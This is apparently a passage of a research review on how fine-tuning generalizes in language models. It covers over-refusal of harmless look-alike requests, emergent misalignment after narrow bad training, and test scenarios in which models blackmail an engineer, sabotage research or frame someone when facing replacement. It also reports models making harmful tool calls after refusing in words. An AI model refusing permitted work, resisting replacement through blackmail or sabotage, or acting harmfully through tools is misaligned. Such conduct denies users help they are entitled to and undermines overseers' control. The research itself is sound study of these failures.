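*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. Some claimed that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They have since found it in several families of models, and after training on other narrow material, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

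*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control that Betley and colleagues also ran. They fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misconduct disappeared. Both versions taught the model to write insecure code, but the model betrayed the person who asked for the code only in the original version.

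The size principle predicts this result badly. The original training data fit both "write insecure code" and "harm people whatever they ask for". If the broader description covers ten times as many requests, three coding examples favor the narrower one by 1,000 to 1, and a few dozen would outweigh any reasonable prior for the broader one. Under weak sampling, the broader description would remain possible no matter how many coding examples the model saw. The control also fits a theory based on hypotheses, since giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it harms nobody.

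Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that models learn the broad lesson, even when the narrow one fits the training data equally well, because the broad solution is easier to learn. According to Zhang and colleagues, this argument is based on measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change in the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights are slightly disturbed. A model can learn the narrow lesson if training also penalizes it for changing its answers in other areas, but without that penalty it tends to learn the broad one.

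This is a kind of preference for simplicity, since "give harmful advice" is a shorter instruction than "give harmful advice about money and behave normally otherwise". But what is simple for a neural network depends on what it already represents, and a model trained on many novels may already have a compact representation of a villain.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing the activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding such activity to a model without the bad training produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the directions contribute to misalignment.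 *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different material and ranked their attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their role in the misalignment. Three of the five top-ranked locations were the same in every model.

Zhang and colleagues looked for conditions that predict how far the misconduct spreads. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with various training schedules, looking for one that taught the financial lesson equally well but caused less misconduct elsewhere, and found none. They tested for harmful answers with 320 questions. When one run had both lower training loss and better conduct than another, its conduct was better by at most about two points on a 100-point scale. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the narrow material, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

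The spread was uneven, though. In one set of results, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores from the model's internal response to each question before the narrow training. The more a question's representation overlapped with those of the training requests, the more similarly they shifted during fine-tuning. This relationship was strong in a middle layer and much weaker in the last. It resembles a generalization gradient, with distance measured inside the model. The researchers suspect that models fail to learn how far a lesson applies when the training data lack varied, clearly separable cases, which matches the theories' account of negative examples.

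Some of the apparent generalization may occur because fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a website where users vote on answers. The worst-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the best-rated ones caused some, and it is hard to see what bad lesson a model could draw from good chemistry answers.

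Other work raises doubts about the measurements. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that effect disappeared when the team controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for the broad generalization as contested. Its benchmark compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, which should help separate a learned norm from general damage. The security-course control makes it unlikely that damage explains everything, because the code was nearly the same in both versions.

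### The same refusals in two different networks

When a developer trains a model to refuse, whether the refusals spread beyond the cases the developer intended may depend on how the model originally learned its skills. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) showed this with two-layer networks in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. Each network learned two tasks, copying the first symbol of a short string and copying the last, and had to infer from four examples in the prompt which task applied.

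Bruijns and colleagues trained some networks on an even mix of two tasks from the start, and others on a mix that began with 90% of one task and gradually became even. They then fine-tuned every network to refuse one task and keep doing the other, with the permitted task making up a tenth of the training cases. The networks that had started with an uneven mix learned to refuse the right task and seldom refused the other. Those trained on an even mix throughout went through a phase in which they often refused the permitted task as well.

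To explain the difference, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention in networks that had not yet learned to refuse. In networks trained on an even mix, accuracy fell to about 52% on one task and 43% on the other, so both tasks relied on the same component. In networks that had started with an uneven mix, accuracy on copying the first symbol fell to 2%, but accuracy on copying the last stayed at 99%. Refusal training built on the components each network already used, so when the two tasks shared a component, training a network to refuse one affected the other.

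Earlier learning also mattered in Ayars and Nichols's experiments, but it changed what people expected of a new rule, whereas these networks differed in how they had organized two skills. A large model might represent burglary and locksmithing very differently and still use many of the same internal mechanisms to answer questions about them. It is unknown whether the order of pretraining matters as much in large models. The comparison also left out the 78 of 100 evenly trained networks that never learned both tasks well.

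### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Examples in a prompt | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler concepts are easier to learn | Holds in four models from 2024 | Fits emergent misalignment, if "simple" means easy for the network to represent |
| Generalization fades with distance from the examples | Mostly absent in o1-mini | Partly holds, with distance measured inside the model |
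| More positive examples narrow the concept | Mostly fails in older models unless the prompt mentions the relevant properties | No direct test; emergent misalignment counts against it |
| Learners infer more from examples that a teacher chose | Untested | Untested, but the usual loss gives no reason to expect it |

The biggest gap is in the third row. Zhang and colleagues found more spread in models that had learned the narrow material better, but training longer is not the same as adding examples. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one model on 3, 30 and 300 refused office thefts, keep the amount of training equal, and count how often each copy refused a car break-in and a locksmith question. As the number of examples rises, both refusal rates should fall under strong sampling and stay level under weak sampling. If they rose instead, adding more refusals of the same kind would make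 the model less helpful to locksmiths.

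## Why do models refuse harmless requests, and which added examples correct it?

Researchers have run a rough version of that test. They added different numbers of refusals to a model's training data and counted how often the model then refused harmless requests. It refused more of them when trained on more refusals. But the added refusals covered many kinds of harm, not just office theft, so the results don't test the size principle cleanly.

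### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Almost any model will answer a plainly harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe, so testers use harmless requests that look harmful. The best-known collection, XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe requests, plus unsafe ones for comparison. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used 50 safe requests from an early version. These included words with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time"), harmless targets ("kill weeds in my garden") and discrimination against imaginary victims, such as black olives.

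*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 340 safe and 240 unsafe requests. Some of the unsafe requests were made by changing a safe one as little as possible. For example, a question about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights became a question about strangling a person. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe requests, and Qwen2-VL, a small model that also handles images, refused about 27%. On the unsafe requests, where refusing is correct, Qwen2-VL refused 91% and DeepSeek-R1 refused 81%.

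OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, is much larger because language models wrote it. A model rewrites harmful requests as harmless ones that resemble them, and other models check the results. It contains 80,000 requests, including a hard subset of 1,319 that even strong models tend to refuse. Refusal rates on this subset are therefore far above everyday rates. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, built a pool of requests in the same way, and Llama 2 7B refused 6% of it. When they selected the requests nearest the model's boundary between harmful and harmless, it refused 61% of them.

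Measured refusal rates also depend on how responses are scored. Xue and colleagues counted responses containing phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and found that Llama 2 7B Chat refused 4.9% of the hard OR-Bench requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, used another model to judge responses and found that the same model failed to comply with 74% of a held-out part of that subset. Scoring alone may not explain the gap, but it makes comparing rates between studies unsafe. Comparisons within a study are more reliable.

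Real conversations also have context that single requests lack. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios with 20 requests each, all harmless within the scenario. In one, a user learning German asks for a translation of a question about buying weapons on the dark web. Across the scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with about 70% of the first five requests but only 56% of all twenty. However, after the first request, the models saw only the new request and up to four of their own earlier responses, not the description of the scenario, so they may have refused later requests because they could no longer tell what the scenario was.

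### What happens as refusals accumulate

In 2023, many models that anyone could download had little or no safety training. Bianchi and colleagues wanted to know how few examples would fix this. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. For the safety examples, they took questions people had written to provoke harmful answers, and had GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals.

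Even 100 safety examples made the model's responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful, with no clear loss on tests of general ability. But as the number of safety examples grew, the model refused more safe requests that resembled harmful ones. With 2,000 safety examples, only 9% of the training data, it gave overcautious responses to more than half of the 50 XSTest requests.

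Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same safety data with Llama 2 7B and scored the harmfulness of its responses from 0 to 4:

| Safety examples added to 20,000 ordinary ones | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average harm score | 2.37 | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

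The first 350 examples produced 90% of the total improvement. Over-refusal rose with the number of examples here too, so the later examples added little safety while making the model less helpful.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, varied the share of safety data over the whole range, using a model with about a billion weights:

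| Safety data as a share of training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False refusals on XSTest | 63% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 84% | 86% | 82% | 81% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

The measured refusal rate rises as safety data is added, apart from a dip in the middle. But a rate of 63% with no safety data is strange. Either the ordinary data already contained many refusals, or the measure counts something besides refusals, so the trend is more informative than the individual rates.

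Refusals in a prompt can have the same effect. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks after showing them up to 20 refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the tasks without the examples, 5.4% after three and 14.8% after 20. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B went only from 0 to 0.8%, but a much larger Llama reached 12.8%, so size alone does not explain the difference.

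The size principle predicts the reverse. More variety among the refused requests should widen the boundary, but a random sample of 100 probably covers most of the kinds of harm in the safety data. Going from 100 examples to 2,000 adds only a little variety while multiplying the number of examples by twenty, so a learner that assumed strong sampling should, on balance, have become more confident that weeds fall outside the norm. The models with more safety examples also got more training on refusals, which complicates the comparison.

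An exemplar model, in which a learner compares each new case with all its stored examples, predicts the trend correctly. Suppose a question about killing weeds has a similarity of 0.02 to each refused request and 0.001 to each of 20,000 answered ones:

| Refused requests in training | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for refusing | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Support for answering | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
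| **Chance of refusing the weed question** | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The similarities are invented, but the chance of refusal would rise whatever they were. This matches Hendrickson and colleagues' finding that when people saw two categories, extra examples of one pushed its boundary outward.

Some of the over-refusal may simply come from mistakes in the data. When Pham and colleagues sorted Bianchi's safety examples by type, they found some that refused harmless requests. One pairs a request for research on the laws about store robberies in Kentucky with a response that begins "No, robbery is illegal in Kentucky". A model that learns from this example to refuse legal research has generalized correctly from a bad label.

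### How refusal reaches harmless requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The request also contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me", "create a video" and "endorse my product". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, without marking "fake" as the reason. The model can therefore lower its loss by connecting refusal with any of these phrases, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

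To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They then had it rewrite the harmless versions three times, moving further from the original each time. Before safety training, the model, a version of Llama 3 that somebody had altered to refuse less, answered nearly all of these. The table shows how often it refused them before and after:

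| Test request | Before training | After training in which only refusals count (α = 1) | After training in which refusals have a weight of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless version of a training request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in different words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Elements dropped freely | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When only refusals counted, the model refused almost everything, as the tiny model with two adjustable numbers did after long training. When answered requests were included, the last column shows a shallow generalization gradient. The model still refused 45% of requests that had little in common with the training data. In the filing-cabinet example, such a request is how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment".

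Llama 2 showed a similar decline after a somewhat different form of safety training, refusing 66.9% of the closest versions and 31.7% of the most distant ones. Before this training, it had refused 22.2% and 3.2% respectively, so part of the decline was already present. Training raised the refusal rate by about 45 percentage points for the closest versions and 29 for the most distant.

Yuan and colleagues offer more direct evidence that individual words affect refusals. They used a standard method to estimate how much each word contributes to a refusal, and the words it identified matched those people had marked as sensitive 82% of the time. When a model reworded the safe requests to avoid such words, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rose from 91.6% to 98.7%. The rewording was meant to preserve the meaning, so the original wording probably caused most of the refusals.

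Chen and colleagues describe what happens in the model's weights. For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also reduces the loss on the other. The gradients of refused harmful requests are very similar, so they add up, while those of ordinary requests point in many directions and partly cancel.

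Now take a harmless look-alike and compute two gradients for it, one for training the model to refuse it and one for training the model to answer it. Chen and colleagues found that the harmful requests' gradients overlap more with the first. A step of training on harmful requests therefore shifts the model's preference on the look-alike, roughly by

change in log(probability of refusal ÷ probability of helpful answer) = step size × (overlap with the refusal gradient − overlap with the answer gradient)

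If the step size is 0.1 and the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.2, each step adds 0.04 to the log-odds of refusal. After 100 steps the total is 4, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 55. A look-alike that started with odds of 1 to 99 would end at 55 to 99, or a 36% chance of refusal, even though the model never trained on it. In practice the overlaps change during training, and including answered look-alikes in the training data lowers the odds of refusal.

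*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports a similar pattern in three models fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes rose together. The paper also estimates how strongly training on one request affects the response to another. Harmful requests had a large effect on look-alikes from the start, and this effect hardly changed during safety training, which suggests that the models learned to treat the two as similar during pretraining. Even a request to describe how a hurricane forms had about a 10% probability of refusal for part of the training.

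Liu and colleagues point to how repetitive the refusals are. They measured the variety of words in the responses by their entropy, which was 9.2 bits in one large safety collection and 12.1 in ordinary data. Those values are roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among 580 words and among 4,200. Two other safety collections fell in between. *Refuse without Refusal* also attributes models' reliance on superficial cues to stock refusal phrases. Repetition fits Chen's account well, since training a model to produce the same sentence many times should give similar gradients.

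Liu and colleagues argue that repetitive data distorts the model's internal states. Their method, FlowLens, finds the few directions along which those states vary most. As the share of safety data grew, the variation concentrated in fewer directions, a main direction drifted, and false refusals rose. When they added a loss term meant to correct the distortion, the refusal rate on XSTest fell from 49% to 14%.

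This success may count against the explanation. The abstract describes the new term as a penalty on concentrated variation, but minimizing the formula in the paper makes a model concentrate its variation more. If the experiment used that formula, over-refusal fell even though the remedy increased its supposed cause. Although the data is known to be repetitive, it is not well established that this repetition causes false refusals by concentrating variation.

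### Matched requests against ordinary ones

If models refuse harmless requests because the wording resembles that of harmful requests in training, they should also be trained on requests with the same wording that they should answer. Xue and colleagues therefore added the 248 harmless versions of the training requests to the training data, with helpful answers. These are near misses, or close to it. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca, a public collection.

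The table gives the results for Llama 3, which the team trained with demonstrations in one experiment and with rewards in another.

| | Before training | Demonstrations, 22,000 generic | Demonstrations, 248 matched | Rewards, 22,000 generic | Rewards, 248 matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | | | |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
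| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests (JBench-B) | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1k) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| **Harmful requests not refused** | | | | | |
| SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| JBench-H | 80% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
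| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The matched requests did far better than a generic set almost 90 times as large. In an exemplar model, this could happen only if each matched request were about 90 times as similar to the test requests as a generic one. Similarity falls exponentially with distance, so if it halves with each step, the generic requests need to be only six or seven steps farther from the test requests.

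Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 also refused fewer harmless requests of every kind with the matched set. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but their tables show this in only two of twenty comparisons. Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 56% to 39% on JBench-B, and the rate for Llama 3 trained with rewards fell from 5.0% to 4.4% on everyday requests. In most of the others, the model still refused more than it had before safety training, and it refused more than half of the hard look-alikes.

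Safety fell slightly with demonstrations, by at most about 7 percentage points for any model and test. It fell more with rewards, and Llama 3 failed to refuse a quarter of the SorryBench requests. Both figures come from counting refusal phrases, so a response without one counts as a failure to refuse even if it gives no real help.

The generic condition also looks unusually bad. The model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which is surprising after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, models trained on a similar mix of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals turned down only 28% to 66% of OR-Bench requests. Xue's training may have given refusals unusual influence. If so, matched requests would have a smaller advantage under training that gave refusals less influence.

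A further experiment makes it clear that the closeness of the match is doing the work. Xue and colleagues replaced the matched requests with the looser rewrites and trained Llama 3 again:

| Harmless requests used in training | Everyday requests refused | Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless versions of the training requests | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| The same with one element dropped | 54.6% | 3.5% |
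| The same with elements dropped freely | 60.3% | 4.2% |
| 22,000 generic instructions | 57.2% | 1.4% |

Dropping a single element removed nearly all of the benefit, whereas in the earlier test, dropping one element from a request barely changed the chance that the model would refuse it. Perhaps GPT-4o often dropped the element that the model had connected with refusal. An answered request can weaken that connection only if it contains the element.

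### Other ways to choose the examples

Matched requests take work to produce, so a developer might hope that any harmless look-alikes would do. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tested this by adding look-alikes from XSTest, with helpful answers, to the safety training. It also tested contrastive refinement, a step before safety training that uses the same look-alikes without answers. This step trains the model so that its internal representations of look-alikes and harmful requests become less similar to each other, while those within each group become more similar.

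| Model | OR-Bench requests refused after ordinary safety training | With look-alikes added | With contrastive refinement first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 41% | 15% |

Adding look-alikes helped one model and had no effect on the other two. The look-alikes made up only about 1% of the training data and were not based on its harmful requests, which may be why they helped so much less than Xue's matched requests. Contrastive refinement helped all three models, and safety stayed within two points of its previous level or improved. However, the refinement slightly lowered scores on general knowledge, and Llama 3 lost about five points on two of the tests.

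In terms of Shepard's law, contrastive refinement changes the distances between cases instead of adding cases at the boundary. If burglary and locksmithing start out close together in the model, a refusal of one tends to spread to the other. Moving them apart first makes the same refusals spread less.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods on models that already had safety training, using 500 examples that included look-alikes with helpful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples cut Llama 2 7B's failures on the hard OR-Bench requests from 74% to 34%, a much larger drop than look-alikes had achieved in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. In Chen's data, a fifth of the examples were look-alikes, and some of those came from OR-Bench itself. The same training slightly raised failures on Google's Gemma 7B, from 38% to 42%.

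Contrastive refinement had a smaller advantage in this comparison, reducing failure rates to 27% for Llama 2 and 37% for Gemma. Chen's method combines contrastive training with a correction to the gradients. The correction finds ten directions that capture most of the harmful requests' gradients and removes them from the updates that look-alikes produce. The combined method had failure rates of 23% and 30%, with little change in safety. For Llama 2, the correction alone gave 28% and contrastive training alone gave 31%, so both seem to contribute. Llama 2's gains over ordinary fine-tuning were smaller, at 5 and 2 points, on two benchmarks that had supplied no training examples.

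Another approach is to train on harmless look-alikes close to the model's boundary between answering and refusing, as a good teacher would in the rectangle game. Pan and colleagues used a model's internal representations to find such requests, then trained the model to prefer answering them. This lowered Qwen2.5's refusal rate on hard OR-Bench requests from 52.3% to 49.5%, only slightly better than the 50.8% achieved with randomly chosen look-alikes. Results for Llama 2 were similar. This approach may have worked much less well than matching because a request can lie close to the boundary without sharing the wording that causes a refusal.

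Pham and colleagues instead focused on selecting the refusal examples. They sorted Bianchi's safety examples by type of harm, took equal numbers from each type, and kept only genuine refusals of harmful requests. With 150 examples chosen this way, the harm score was 1.19, compared with 1.48 for 150 random examples. With 1,000 examples, the scores were nearly equal (0.53 and 0.57). Choosing varied examples therefore reduces over-refusal indirectly, by letting a developer reach a given level of safety with fewer refusal examples.

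These results suggest that varied examples of refusals extend the norm to more kinds of harm, while examples of answering harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones keep the model from refusing such requests. A developer who adds only refusals can expect the model to refuse more harmless requests, and one who adds only answers can expect it to comply with more harmful ones.

### What matched examples do not fix

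Matched requests can correct only the associations that their own wording covers. The harmful requests in Xue's training data did not contain every alarming word, and the model already had associations from earlier training. Llama 3 refused 17% of the hard look-alikes before Xue's team trained it. This may partly explain why it still refused so many of them afterwards.

Some harmless requests differ from harmful ones only in their context. The German learner's question about buying weapons is word for word the same as a buyer's. A near miss for this case has to be a whole conversation, so a list of single requests can't include one.

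A model can also refuse a harmless request because it applies a sensible norm to a situation it has misread. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest flagship model, sometimes mistook files in its own workspace for suspicious third-party code and refused to edit them. Caution about unknown code is reasonable, and more examples of harmless code would not necessarily teach the model which files were its own.

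Matched examples also do not settle where the boundary should be. One of Yuan and colleagues' scenarios, set in a world of magic, includes a question about secretly suffocating somebody by controlling particles in the air. They label it harmless, but a developer might reasonably disagree. The boundary is also uncertain in biology, where *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign research requests in 55 of 60 trials. Those refusals may be over-generalization, or they may reflect a developer's decision to accept many mistaken refusals in a dangerous field. If they are deliberate, adding examples of answered biology requests would change the developer's policy rather than correct an error in how the model learned it.

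## Why does safety training miss cases it was meant to cover?

Training a model on refusals can make it turn down harmless questions about weeds and Christmas lights, and can also miss cases that its developers cared about a great deal. Anthropic documented these misses most fully in tests where Claude 4, after safety training on conversations, misbehaved as an agent with tools.

The tests came from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 case study of models from several developers. The testers deliberately gave each model a goal it had no harmless way to reach. The models preferred an ethical route when they had one, and Anthropic knew of no such misconduct in real use at the time. The rates in these tests therefore measure how often models misbehave when they have no harmless option, not how often they misbehave in ordinary work.

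In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would fix the problem by fine-tuning copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. They averaged each copy's misconduct rate over three scenarios where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The average was 22% before any extra training.

### Training on cases like the test

The team first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Sonnet 4 on examples of good conduct in situations much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, such as by sabotaging a rival system. The team collected responses, discarded those in which the AI chose the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Misconduct on the test fell only to 15%.

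The team then had the model write new responses with an added instruction, for example to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI, and removed the instruction before training. The AI didn't take the bait in either set of responses, but in the new set it more often reasoned about its ethical obligations. In one new response, an AI facing replacement points out that altering performance data would falsify records, agrees that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of this kind cut misconduct to about 3%.

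A third set of examples looked much less like the test. Here a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one conversation, a power grid's security architect wants to let automatic defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a new limit, because operations staff and executives should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes:

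| Material added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misconduct in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, where the AI declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

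Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same weakness in test-like training. After Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky because the developer loses a way to detect misconduct without removing much of it.

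The theories of concept learning do not explain why the first set of examples worked so badly. They predict generalization from which cases the learner sees and how each is labeled. Both sets of test-like dilemmas covered similar cases with the same label, since the AI always refused to misbehave, yet the first set left five times as much misconduct as the other. The sets differed in the rest of the AI's response. An AI that declines to sabotage a rival and carries on with its work could be following many norms, including "stay busy with the assigned task".

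The responses written under an extra instruction may also have changed the model more because they differed more from what it would normally write. The first set consisted of the model's own ordinary responses, and Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests. If it gives good conduct a probability of 0.78, the loss on that choice is only 0.25, so training has little to correct. The comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of ethical reasoning.

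Moving the dilemma from the AI to a user was also not enough by itself. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution more closely. When the team skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original rate. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised the full method's rate only to 2%.

### What a model falls back on

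Kutasov and colleagues think that a model returns to habits from pretraining wherever its safety training is sparse. Suppose, for example, that safety training controls a model's behavior in two thirds of dilemmas and prevents all misconduct there. If the model's pretraining habits lead to harm in 60% of the remaining dilemmas, it misbehaves in 20% of dilemmas overall. Extending the training to cover nine tenths of dilemmas would lower that rate to 6%. Improving the habits instead, so that they lead to harm only 15% of the time, would lower it to 5%. Doing both would lower it to 1.5%.

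To test the idea, the team changed the AI's name in the research sabotage scenario. Sonnet 4 often misbehaved when it was called Claude, but it misbehaved considerably more under randomly chosen names. Its good conduct evidently depended partly on its name, and no developer would have intended to limit the norm that way. But this result doesn't show where the bad conduct came from.

The team therefore tried to change the habits directly. It trained the underlying pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary conversations. None of the stories was aimed at the test scenarios, yet misconduct fell significantly compared with a copy trained without any stories. This fits the hypothesis, but without a copy trained on other fiction, it is unclear how much the stories' moral content mattered. The stories may also have taught the norm directly, as unusually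 detailed examples, instead of changing the model's default habits.

A rival explanation is that some other part of Claude 4's training encouraged the misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues doubt this because alignment kept improving when they trained several versions of a smaller model further with rewards. However, they used only exercises that targeted harmlessness, so their result makes it unlikely that safety exercises of that kind caused the problem but is much weaker evidence about training for coding and other skills.

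Broader coverage also helped, even when it was superficial. Most of Anthropic's safety exercises had consisted of a harmful request with little or no other text. The team kept the requests but added longer, more varied background instructions and tool definitions, which describe a tool and how to call it. The model never needed the tools, but it improved somewhat faster on the agent tests than a model trained only on the plain exercises. The team added the instructions and tool definitions together, so either could have been responsible.

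### The gap between words and actions

Tool definitions could plausibly matter that much, because merely showing a model some tools makes it refuse less. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, put the same harmful requests to eight open models under different conditions. The table shows how often three of the models refused, and the average for all eight:

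| | Plain conversation | Instructions for an agent, but no tools | Tools visible, with an instruction to answer in words | Tools visible, with an instruction to use them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| **Average of eight models** | 92.2% | 94.3% | 68.9% | 53.0% |

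Telling a model to act as an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Adding tools lowered the refusal rate by about 25 percentage points on average, even though the model was told to reply in words, and telling it to use the tools lowered the rate by another 16. Part of the 25-point drop might come from the measurement, because a judge model read the answers in the two conditions without tools, while a program looked for the harmful tool call when tools were present.

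Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, with or without tools, so the models did not simply fail to recognize harm when tools were present. But with tools, this signal had to be much stronger before the model refused. The signal also relied on partly different components in the two settings. In seven of the models, disabling the neurons that contributed most to the signal in one setting weakened it more in that setting than disabling the neurons that contributed most in the other. Safety training on conversations might therefore strengthen components that matter less when the model uses tools.

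A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still act on it. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching a web page and asked each model either to summarize a given page or to use it for a harmful purpose. The models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the summary requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. In about a third of the calls made for harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal.

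Mistral 7B showed the opposite mismatch. It called the tool for only 8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, so a developer who checked only tool calls would have thought it the safest. But it often gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge. With those answers included, it responded harmfully to 67% of the requests, and only two models did worse.

Nawal and colleagues also tested whether refusal training in plain text carries over to tool calls, and found that it partly did. In three cases where the model kept using the tool for harmless requests, it made harmful calls less often but did not stop making them. Each case had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

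Other measurements of the gap vary widely. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested 2,304 prompts and found that a model made unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests it had refused in conversation. The internal signal behind refusals was weaker during tool use in four of five models. But restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of them, so a weaker signal can't be the whole explanation. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a smaller gap in models that handle both images and text. On average, they failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often when they used tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, the safest of them without tools, the failure rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

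### Can distance predict the missed cases?

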